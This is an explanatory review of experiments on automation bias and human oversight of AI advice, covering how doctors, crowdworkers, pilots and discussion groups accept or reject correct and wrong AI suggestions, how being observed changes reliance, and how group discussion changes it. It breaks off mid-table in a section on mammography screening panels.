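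The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. On Rosbach and colleagues' scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance was 0.18 lower among experts with over 15 years of practice than among those with under five, other things being equal. But only two of the 28 experts had under five years of practice, and an expert who relies on the AI less may simply be rejecting more of its good advice.

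Experts who felt surer of their unaided estimates later relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt surer of their estimates while using it relied on it more. The second result may arise partly because experts who have moved towards the AI's figure are reassured to see it close to their own. Managers should therefore be careful about assuming that a confident answer needs no further check.

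### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

People might follow fewer wrong suggestions if they had to write down their own answer first. Skitka's students saw the aid's instruction during the event and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Chanda and colleagues' physicians committed to an answer before seeing the suggestion. When their answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 35% of cases. The comparison is only suggestive, because the students and physicians also differed in expertise, task and how much else they had to do.

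Everett and colleagues ran a trial in which doctors consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that, in either order, the doctors made better diagnoses than with conventional resources alone.

Deciding first protects a person's right answers from bad advice, but it may also make her keep a wrong answer when the advice is good. Berger and colleagues' data point to this risk, since people adopted only a third of the correct suggestions that contradicted them.

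Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the office accepts their answer. If they disagree, a second person decides. This way, nobody has to weigh advice against an answer they have already given. The researchers simulated this procedure with judgements that people had made without AI, and it beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average.

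The gain came from using more of the AI's correct answers. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. When the AI erred, this procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right most of the time, so it might not suit an office where the main concern is the AI's errors.

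It would also need a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The people in the simulation did not know they were settling a dispute. In an office, the second handler would probably guess that the software and a colleague had disagreed, and might side with the colleague.

### Explanations, warnings and forced reflection

Developers often add explanations to help people judge an AI's suggestions. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make users more accepting of a system but often fail to improve their decisions. Technical explanations can be too demanding, and simplistic ones can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI.

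In one medical experiment that *AI Consilium* cites, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI suggestions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. In Berger and colleagues' data, dermatologists did no better with explanations than with suggestions alone.

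Readers can check sources, which might make them seem more useful than explanations. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each cited source supported the model's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct.

| | No source seemed to support the answer | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
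| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. On questions that three of them had rated, the model was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting source, and 66% of the time when they did not. But most of the physicians who had been right accepted a wrong answer when it came with a convincing source. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and convincing sources were not assigned at random, so a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously.

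Warnings have done better in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, calculated from the output of three other language models. Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

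The two warnings came together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The traffic light also in effect gave the physicians a second opinion from three other models, so it may have helped even if they thought no harder. It might help less in a real hospital. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they could make the same mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light would then be green.

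Forced reflection makes people do some work before they can accept a suggestion. Romeo and Conti consider this the most promising approach, because people who put more effort into verifying advice are less complacent when it is wrong. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did similar work when they were required to rate the sources, yet they still changed 17 right answers to the model's wrong ones. They might have changed more without the rating, but the study had no comparison group that skipped it.

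Reflection takes time on every file, including those where the suggestion is right. If two suggestions in 100 are wrong, a handler who has to write a reason for accepting each one will write 98 reasons for accepting correct suggestions. She may well start pasting in the same sentence each time. An employer could limit the burden by requiring reflection only where an error is likely or expensive, as the checking rule in the previous section implies, but would need a way to recognise those files.

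### What short tasks with planted errors leave out

Experiments usually plant errors much more often than AI makes them at work. Half of the suggestions in the faulty arm of the Pakistani trial were wrong. Doctors who see many obvious mistakes may grow suspicious, so they might follow a larger share of errors in a hospital where the AI rarely fails. But rare errors also do less damage in total. A 14-point difference in a trial with errors in half the cases is therefore a poor guide to the effect in a hospital with errors in one case out of fifty.

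Tasks that last an hour also give people little chance to change. A handler who uses the same software for a year may learn where it fails, lose some of her own skill, or stop trusting it after it makes a bad mistake. The pathologists returned after two weeks, but only to look at the same 20 images again.

The stakes in experiments also differ from those at work. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of the 88 studies that described the pay, 41 mentioned only a fixed sum. A crowdworker paid a fixed sum to play a judge can earn more per hour by accepting every suggestion quickly, so what looks like trust in the AI may only be a wish to finish. This objection applies less to professionals, but doctors judging written cases put no patients at risk and can't be sued or praised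 afterwards.

Most of these tasks also prevent participants from getting information the AI lacks, which would be the best reason to override it. The images and written cases come with a fixed set of facts, and participants cannot call a former employer or ask the patient another question. They might do better at overriding wrong suggestions if they could.

Private correction is almost impossible in these experiments because the researchers record every answer and already know about every error, having planted or checked it beforehand. Participants also have no record to correct quietly and no colleagues who will later encounter the same error. The experiments can therefore measure how often participants spot errors, but not whether they would have told anyone.

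## How being observed changes reliance on AI

Few people in those experiments had reason to care what an employer thought of how they used the AI. A claims handler does, because the software logs which suggestions she accepts and her manager can read the log. The manager may hope that this makes her check more carefully, but the effect seems to depend on what the manager looks at. People sometimes catch more errors when they must answer for their accuracy, but they may reject good advice along with bad when others can see how much they rely on AI.

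### A job where the evaluator could see who followed the AI

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested the effect of visible reliance on AI in a real job. In July 2025 he used Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to hire 450 freelancers in the United States with experience in fields such as data labelling. The job paid $10 for about half an hour.

Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Workers first chose a category on their own, then saw an AI's answer. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch. The instructions said, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it sometimes missed images that look easy to people. Unaided, no worker was more accurate than the AI.

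The workers were competing for a second job at double the pay. They knew that 30% of them would get an offer, based on scores from a human-resources specialist. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge only who would be most accurate if they came back to do the same task with the same AI.

Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. In the private group, the specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy. In the public group, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The third group was treated like the public group, but workers were also told that the specialist knew all candidates had passed a careful screening and had good records on Upwork. This message made no measurable difference, so the table combines the two groups whose reliance the specialist could see.

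| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (images where it disagreed) | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Over 50 images, a worker whose reliance was visible switched about two fewer times and ended with one or two more errors than a worker whose reliance was private. There is weak evidence that visible workers also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, compared with 21 seconds in the private group. Those answers weren't measurably better, and the small difference between the groups could easily be chance.

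The workers who were being watched made fewer switches, but they chose which ones to give up no better than if they had picked at random. If they had become choosier, they would have given up mostly the switches that didn't help, and the average gain per switch would have risen. In the private group, 30.5 switches per 100 images produced 23.8 more right answers, or 0.78 per switch. In the visible groups the figure was 0.77. Almog also took the private group's answers and cancelled 14% of the switches at random. The gain from the AI fell to 20.4 points, almost exactly what the visible groups achieved (20.3).

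They could have looked more independent at a much lower price. In Almog's model, a worker who wants only to be accurate switches when her confidence in her own answer, *p*, is below the AI's accuracy, *κ*. If she expects a penalty for relying on the AI, she switches only when

*p* < *κ* − *λ*

where *λ* is the penalty for a switch, measured in points of accuracy. With *κ* at 85% and *λ* at 20 points, she keeps her own answer whenever she is more than 65% sure of it. Each switch she gives up then costs her at most 20 points of accuracy, because she gives up only the ones where she was nearly as likely to be right as the AI. In the experiment, each abandoned switch cost roughly 60 to 80 points, depending on whether one counts the slightly better first answers. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the workers either feared an enormous penalty or were bad at picking which advice to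 refuse.

The reduction was similar in all parts of the 50-image task, and Almog found no clear differences by gender, ethnicity, education or experience on the platform. The reduction also made the combination of human and AI less useful, as 18.5% of workers whose reliance was visible beat the AI's own accuracy of 85%, compared with 24.7% of those in the private group.

### What the workers feared

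After the last image, the workers learned that the firm would leave feedback on their public profiles and that they could choose one of three sentences to include. One praised their effort, one their skill and one their confidence in their own judgement. In the private group, 57% chose effort, 31% chose skill and 12% chose confidence. Workers in the other groups also learned that the feedback would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, and 26% of them chose confidence.

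Participants believed that future employers would read the feedback, so they had reason to choose it carefully. Almog concludes that they feared heavy use of AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. The instructions nudged them a little by saying that heavy reliance might worry employers and that the right sentence could help. But this hint didn't favour confidence over the other two traits, so it can't easily explain why praise for confidence became more popular and praise for effort and skill less so. It may have made the shift larger. Even when their AI use was visible, nearly half still preferred praise for effort.

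Almog ultimately left workers' AI use out of the feedback for everyone. Northwestern University's ethics committee had worried that disclosing it could harm the workers, so he let them object, and about 30% did.

The workers' fears were realistic, at least about people like themselves. Almog asked 93 of the rehired workers, all from the groups whose reliance had been visible, to score 20 profiles of other returning workers. Each profile gave a worker's accuracy and share of switches in the first job. The evaluators earned 25 cents for every right answer their partner gave in the second job, and a higher score made someone more likely to become their partner. They therefore had a financial reason to care only about accuracy.

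On average, each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by one point, and each additional percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36 points. Almog could detect a clear individual pattern for 70 evaluators, and 69 of them marked people down for using the AI, even though they had been through the same treatment themselves.

The penalty for switching may reflect more than prejudice. If two people both finish with 80% accuracy and one switched half as often, she probably got more images right by herself, and an evaluator might take that as a sign of talent. But the second job came with the same AI, so final accuracy on the first job already directly measured what the evaluators had to predict. A penalty of 0.36 makes sense only if heavy switchers tend to do worse on the second job than their first result suggests.

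Even in front of such evaluators, the workers would have been better off using the AI more. Switching 4.3 points less often would have saved them about 1.5 points of score, but the 2.7 points of lost accuracy would have cost them 2.7. (The human-resources specialist may have weighed the two differently.)

Almog had expected the message about screening and good records to reduce the problem. Many workers wrote afterwards that the message raised the specialist's expectations, so they used less AI to try to meet them. He treats the message as a rough imitation of a longer working relationship, in which a manager already knows what someone can do. Visible reliance might therefore still matter less to a handler whose manager has known her work for ten years.

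### The same effect with no job at stake

People may also avoid AI advice simply because they are embarrassed to be seen taking it. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave the same task to 220 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. At the end, everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two, in which Almog told them whether they had won a $5 bonus. Half of the participants knew that he would also compare their use of the AI with the average. His opinion of them couldn't affect their bonus, which depended only on whether their final answer to one randomly chosen image was right, and they had no reason to expect to meet him again.

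Expecting this comparison lowered switching from 44.0% to 39.5% of images, and accuracy from 80.9% to 78.2%. So participants reduced their chance of the bonus to avoid looking too dependent on a computer in front of a stranger. By Almog's calculation, they replaced AI answers that were right 85% of the time with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. Each group had 110 people. Among those expecting the comparison, 42 said they felt uncomfortable about the coming call, against 27 in the other group. Fewer of those expecting the comparison strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38 against 55), which suggests that some knew they were holding back.

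In this experiment, only non-white participants responded to the comparison, so the whole reduction came from them. This difference may well be due to chance, because the Upwork experiment had twice as many people and showed no such difference. If it were a general pattern, it would matter a great deal to an employer.

Both experiments used an AI that was far better at the task than the people were, so almost any fall in switching to its answers reduced accuracy. If the AI had usually been wrong when it disagreed with people, the same embarrassment would have improved their results. A little embarrassment might have helped Skitka's students, who followed most of their aid's wrong instructions. In both experiments, people were less willing to take the AI's advice when others could see them relying on it, but they were no better at judging that advice.

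### Answering for accuracy

Psychologists had long before studied a different kind of pressure called *accountability*, in which a person expects to have to justify her decisions to someone. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Students flew simulated flights with an automated aid, much as in Skitka's other experiment. The researchers made some students feel accountable for their speed, accuracy or overall performance, and made no such demand of the others.

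Students who had to answer for accuracy or for overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. The students who made fewer errors also checked the aid's information more often, which took no noticeable extra time. The pressure seems to have improved their judgement, whereas it did not in Almog's experiments.

One likely reason is what people were held accountable for. Accuracy was visible in all of Almog's Upwork groups, so his experiment measures the effect of also letting an evaluator see how much people relied on the AI. People accountable for accuracy have a reason to reject wrong suggestions and accept right ones, but if their reliance is visible, they have a reason to reject any suggestion, right or wrong.

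The tasks also differed in how well people could check the advice. In flight simulations of this kind, a careful student can look at a gauge to find out whether the aid is wrong, whereas the Upwork workers could only look at the blurred image for longer. Pressure to be accurate probably helps most where people have a good way of checking but aren't using it, as when a claims handler could ring a former employer but usually doesn't.

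A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the researchers had made them accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people who work with automation. In Wilkins's own study, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner, with no researcher in charge in the room. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not clearly in how accountable they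 felt or how heavy they found the work. Because the study used eleven measures on only 40 people, it is weak evidence that expecting an interview changes behaviour.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Accountability helped professionals less. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested experienced airline pilots in a simulator whose automation sometimes failed. The researchers told one group that they would monitor and evaluate its use of the automated systems, then ask the pilots to justify their performance and strategies in an interview. They told the other group that the data computer had broken down, and made this believable by switching off the monitors at the researchers' station and pointing the video camera away from the pilots.

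The difference in instructions had no significant effect on performance. But some pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation, whatever the researchers had told them. These pilots were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu conclude that accountability works for professional pilots who have internalized it, and that airlines should build a culture that supports this. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for students. The researchers did not randomly assign pilots to feel accountable, and they looked for the pattern only after the main comparison had failed. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check her instruments. If so, a campaign to make other pilots feel accountable might change their questionnaire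 answers without making them check much more. Pilots who have just checked everything may also be more likely to say that they felt responsible.

Another possible reason the instructions made no difference is that pilots are used to being evaluated. Their careers depend on regular simulator tests, so they may behave as if they are being examined whenever they sit in a simulator, even with the camera facing the wall. The students had no such habit. If so, telling experienced staff that they are being watched will add little, since they already assume it.

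The audience also matters. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability between people usually helped most when they learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience. People who can't guess what their judge wants to hear have to think the matter through. Almog's workers learned of the evaluation in advance, but they thought the specialist would prefer someone who didn't rely on the AI, so they could just act that way.

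### Judges and the fear of public mistakes

Outside experiments, scrutiny usually comes with other changes. Almog cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), who found that judges used algorithmic recommendations differently when they faced more public scrutiny. But scrutiny was closely tied to the timing of re-election. A judge close to an election has a larger audience and more to lose, so the study can't show whether she is worried about her image or her job.

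Scrutiny may even make people follow recommendations more. In the companion paper, Almog mentions evidence from Albright (2024) that algorithmic recommendations may protect judges' reputations when their mistakes become visible. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who then robs a shop. If the software recommended release, she can cite that recommendation, but if she overrode a recommendation to jail him, she has to defend the decision alone. In terms of the blame threshold described earlier, the Upwork workers behaved as though they expected blame for following the AI, while this judge expects blame for overriding it.

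The two cases may differ because their audiences see different things. The specialist on Upwork saw totals for 50 images, and a high total can look like weakness. Voters hear about one robbery, and the judge then needs an excuse for that decision. A benefit office could create both pressures if it reported monthly how often each handler accepts the software's suggestions and held an inquiry whenever a wrongful payment reached the newspapers. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger.

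A doctor who fears a lawsuit is closer to the judge, because jurors consider a single patient who came to harm. They may blame her for ignoring a correct warning or for following bad advice that departed from normal practice. Experiments with mock jurors therefore need to vary both what the AI advised and what the doctor did to distinguish these two kinds of blame.

### Showing accuracy, reliance or reasons

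An employer can monitor how staff use AI by tracking their accuracy, how often they accept its suggestions, or their reasons for overriding it. These approaches probably have different effects.

The best evidence in favour of observing people comes from the students who were held accountable for their accuracy. Observing accuracy can still change behaviour in unwanted ways if some errors look worse than others. In professional tennis, the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye can overrule an umpire in front of the crowd. Almog mentions research he did with Gauriot, Page and Martin, which found that this public correction changed how bad different types of error were for umpires. If a claims handler's manager hears only about wrongful payments, because wrongly refused applicants rarely complain, the handler has a similar reason to refuse doubtful claims.

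Making reliance on AI visible worsened results in both of Almog's experiments. His model predicts that rewarding AI use would also do harm. If a worker expects each switch to the AI's answer to earn her the equivalent of ten percentage points of accuracy, she will accept an answer that is 85% likely to be right even when she is 90% sure of her own. Employers who score staff on how much they use AI would then lose accuracy, just as employers who disapprove of its use do.

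The number of overrides is unreliable evidence of effective human oversight. A handler who learns that her manager considers her override rate suspiciously low might add some overrides without looking closely at the files. She will appear more independent, but if the software is right nine times out of ten, she will introduce about nine errors for each one she corrects.

Almog's specialist saw accuracy and the number of switches, but not which switches had helped. If evaluators saw how many right and how many wrong suggestions each worker rejected, a worker could look good by rejecting bad advice but not by rejecting advice in general. An office would have to audit files to produce these figures, and none of these experiments showed them to evaluators.

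None of these studies made people record a reason for each override. The pilots and the players of Wilkins's game expected to explain their decisions only once, as a whole, at the end. Explanations given that late may be unreliable. Mosier and colleagues report that when the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were liable to "remember" signals they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Typing a reason into the log at the time of the override makes such false memories less likely, though a busy handler may still write whatever she thinks her manager will accept.

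## Whether group discussion improves the use of AI suggestions

A manager who reads the log learns only afterwards what a handler did with a suggestion, but a colleague can argue with the handler, point out something she overlooked, or talk her out of a bad override. These discussions can happen before anyone has seen the AI's answer, while it is on the screen, or weeks later at a meeting about disputed files. In most experiments, people talk while they can see the AI's answer, so the results are weaker evidence about discussions held earlier or later.

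### What discussion could add

Suppose three handlers like Reviewer A in the earlier example independently judge the same 1,000 suggestions, each rejecting 40% of the 100 wrong ones and 5% of the 900 right ones. Reviewer A alone left 105 errors, slightly more than the 100 the AI would have left without her. If the three decide by majority vote, they leave about 71, because two of them rarely reject the same right suggestion. If any one of them can override a suggestion, they catch 78 of the wrong ones but also reject 128 right ones, leaving 150 errors.

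Discussion can do better than both rules if the handlers can tell a good objection from a bad one once they hear the reasons. In the best case, they uphold every objection to a wrong suggestion and drop every objection to a right one, leaving 22 errors. This is plausible in a benefit office, where a handler who finds a misspelt name can show it to the others. Convincing others of a hunch that a defendant will reoffend is much harder.

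The gain also depends on the handlers making different mistakes. If all three start from the AI's answer, they are more likely to miss the same errors, and then nobody raises an objection.

### Talking before the AI's answer appears

This is the main reason to have people discuss a case before they see what the AI suggests. A direct test would show the AI's answer to some groups before they talk and to others only afterwards. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) showed it to all their groups at the start and left what happens when people don't see it first to future research.

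The closest evidence comes from a procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. This improved on ordinary AI advice, but the two people never spoke and neither had seen the AI's answer, so the gain came from separate judgements rather than discussion.

Talking first might add to that gain, because people could share facts that only one of them knows. It might also eliminate the gain if the most senior handler speaks first, because the others may follow her as readily as they would have followed the AI. An office could guard against this by having everyone write down an answer before anyone speaks. A group that has just agreed on a wrong answer might also be less likely to change it than one person would be, given how often individuals who answer first stick to their own mistakes.

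### A second person at the controls

In a follow-up to the flight simulation described earlier, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the screen and did two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. As before, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

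On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than students working alone. If the members of a pair had watched independently, and each had missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would have missed the same event only about one time in ten, so the pairs would have missed about 0.6 of the six events. With this many crews, an improvement that large would very probably have been detected, but a small one might not have been.

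Skitka had considered beforehand that a second person might not help because of *social loafing*, the tendency to try less hard when others share the responsibility. In earlier research by Harkins and Szymanski, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen. The multiplications are another possible explanation, since they took the co-pilot's eyes off the gauges.

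The experiment tested the effect of adding a second person more than the effect of discussion. The two students didn't have to agree on a response, and Skitka measured their errors but not their conversations. A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center found that the problem persisted among pilots flying in pairs, but no pilots in that study flew alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

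Skitka also varied the training. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, while others learned that they had to. A third group also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of six |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", with the errors explained | 2.59 |

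The explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Neither telling crews that they must check nor adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made a reliable difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, probably because a wrong instruction on the screen can remind a trained student to look at the gauge, but there is no such reminder when the aid fails to announce an event.

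This experiment has some bearing on the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Making participants aware of this bias helped with one kind of error, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

### Strangers in a chat room

Chiang and colleagues came closer to testing discussion itself. They recruited 326 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant and the prediction made by COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that courts have used. Before the six cases that counted, everyone practised on other cases and learned how often they and the program had been right.

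Ninety-three people then worked alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups, which had to agree on each prediction in a chat room before moving on. Every right answer earned a 40-cent bonus.

| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI (all cases) | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Final answers that were right | 55.3% | 57.8% |

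The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in how often people followed the AI are too large for that. Groups were no more selective than people working alone. People working alone rejected 47% of the wrong suggestions and 37% of the right ones, while groups rejected 32% and 24%, so both were only slightly better than chance at choosing which to reject.

Groups might have gained more from a better AI. COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases in the researchers' pool, so groups lost nearly as much by following more of its wrong suggestions as they gained by following more of its right ones. If people followed an AI with 90% accuracy at the same rates, groups would get 72% of cases right and individuals 61%. But groups would still let through 68% of the AI's errors, compared with 53% for individuals. An office that introduced discussion to catch the AI's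 errors would therefore catch fewer of them, even though more of its decisions would be right.

### How the AI entered the conversation

The chat logs may explain how this happened. The chat room opened each discussion with the AI's prediction, and many groups started by saying whether they agreed with it. Some spent the whole discussion on whether the prediction was reasonable. Others argued from the profile and cited the AI as support, and some members reposted the prediction so that nobody forgot it. A few groups appeared to ignore the AI altogether.

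Groups also used the AI to break ties. In one group, one member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

Tie-breaking alone could explain much of the groups' behaviour. Chiang and colleagues planned for groups of three, but dropouts left 43 pairs and 49 groups of three. Suppose each member was as likely to side with the AI as someone working alone, groups of three went with their majority, and pairs who disagreed went with the AI. The groups would then have followed 65% of the wrong suggestions and 77% of the right ones, close to the actual 68% and 76%.

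This calculation is rough because it treats all cases as equally hard and people's judgements as independent. Still, it shows that groups can follow an AI more than individuals do without anybody trusting it more. If the explanation is right, the pairs should have followed more wrong suggestions than the groups of three, about 78% against 54%. In that case, an office could avoid much of the problem by settling disagreements differently, for instance by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

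Groups were also more confident than individuals when they rightly rejected the AI's prediction, rating their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81. Chiang and colleagues suspect that a group rejects a prediction when one member confidently disagrees, and follows it when all its members have weak and differing opinions. In one group, a member pointed out that the defendant had committed only two offences, one of them as a juvenile, and the others soon agreed that he would not reoffend. Deferring to a confident member makes sense if that person is usually right, but that may not be the case when defendants are as hard to judge as these.

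The groups' decisions were fairer than individuals' by one measure. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, compared with about two points for groups. Groups and individuals did not clearly differ on the other measures of fairness.

Group members also gave the AI more credit for right decisions, and themselves less, than people working alone did. They did not blame the AI more for wrong decisions.

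### Groups whose members think differently

Groups whose members reason differently might challenge the AI more. Chiang and colleagues measured how far race and the seriousness of the charge had swayed each person's predictions about eight defendants, made several days earlier without AI. A group counted as diverse only if every pair of members leaned in opposite directions on at least one of these factors.

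The 13 diverse groups followed the AI in 60% of cases, and the other 79 groups did so in 75%. The diverse groups were no more accurate, and they treated otherwise identical defendants less equally: they tended to predict reoffending less often when the defendant was Black. Chiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few diverse groups.

Group size may also have distorted the result for diverse groups. A pair counts as diverse if its two members differ, but a group of three counts only if all three differ from one another. The diverse groups may therefore have been mostly pairs. If so, tie-breaking should have pushed them towards the AI, so tie-breaking can't explain why they followed the AI less.

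The experiment provides little evidence about colleagues who know each other, because its participants were anonymous laypeople who met once. They also had to agree before they could finish a case, whereas a claims handler can leave a disputed file open and call the employer the next day.

### Second opinions without a conversation

Some of the value of a group may come simply from hearing that somebody else disagrees. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, isolated this effect in an experiment where 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answers, which were right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Most also saw the answer of a person who had earlier judged the same reviews without AI.

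With these second opinions, people followed fewer wrong AI suggestions but also rejected more correct ones. Their accuracy did not clearly change, but they took longer and felt more confident in their correct answers. The effect on reliance on the AI was stronger when the second opinions disagreed with it more often.

The second opinions that disagreed most with the AI were also poor advice. They matched its answers on only 30% of the reviews. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, so someone who agreed with it on only six could be right on at most 11. People who took such advice seriously were bound to give up many correct answers. A colleague who disagrees with the AI helps only if she is right often enough when she disagrees.

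In a second experiment, with 516 people, the content of the extra opinion mattered, but it made no difference whether participants believed it came from a person or another AI.

In a third experiment, some of the 336 participants could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer of the AI's errors than comparable participants without the option, and did not reject more of its correct answers. But this held only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The result is encouraging for an office that lets handlers decide which files to discuss with a colleague, since they would not spend time discussing files they have no doubts about.

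The number of advisers who agree may also matter. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people predict incomes, reoffending and the outcomes of speed dates. Participants gave their own answer first and then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. People with three AIs were more accurate than people with one, but having five did not improve accuracy further. When nearly all the AIs agreed, people relied on them too much. People felt less pressure to conform when a single AI disagreed, but wide disagreement confused them.

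Panels of AIs are only loosely comparable to colleagues, who can be offended and may have to keep working together. Still, the finding about the single dissenter fits the chat logs, where one member who gave a reason could change the group's mind.

### Asking a language model to disagree

Groups often lack a member willing to disagree, and researchers have tried to supply one. A *devil's advocate* argues against the favoured answer, whether or not they believe it is wrong. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed using a language model in this role for groups that use AI suggestions.

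Other researchers have used such a model to help junior members of a group disagree with senior ones. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But the model had only a subtle effect on decisions, and another junior participant thought that if the outcome was the same either way, the group might as well save its energy. The researchers suggest that moderate challenge could improve decisions, while too much could overload the group and worsen its mood.

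In one version of the chat room in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), the member in the minority can send an objection privately to the model, which includes it in its own contribution without revealing the source. This could help a handler who has found an error but is afraid to contradict her supervisor. One drawback is that her colleagues can't ask her how she knows.

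The designers of these systems have to decide how far the model may go. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs the model to find out which job applicant the group favours and argue for another in at most 75 words, using only facts.

In the experiments with junior members and the one with job applicants, the model challenges the group members' own opinion, so the results are evidence about dissent in general and only indirectly about catching an AI's errors. A devil's advocate who objected to every suggestion from a good AI would also usually be wrong, and the group would have to recognise the few objections that were right.

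### Explanations in groups

Explanations might help groups with this, since they give people something to argue about. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, gave 43 people explanations of an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. The Austrian employment agency had commissioned the algorithm but never used it. Twelve participants worked alone with an interviewer, and the rest formed eight groups of three to five. All solved tasks about the algorithm and then decided whether the agency should use it.

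The individuals studied the explanations in more depth than the groups did, and did better on the tasks. The groups used the explanations to build a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against the algorithm. With so few participants, the difference on the tasks is only suggestive.

The participants were also judging a whole system, not a single suggestion. A group may be good at asking whether an office should use a program at all, but worse than a careful individual at finding a mistake in one file. An office could use discussion for the first job and leave the second to one person with enough time.

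### Panels that decide about real patients

Breast screening offers evidence from professionals who discuss real cases. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a panel discusses the doubtful ones and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 54,991 women, an AI also read the mammograms. The readers flagged nearly 5,500 women for the panel, which recalled 1,348 of them.

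Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* give the panel's decisions and the share of recalled women who had cancer. The table's last column combines the two.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women the panel recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
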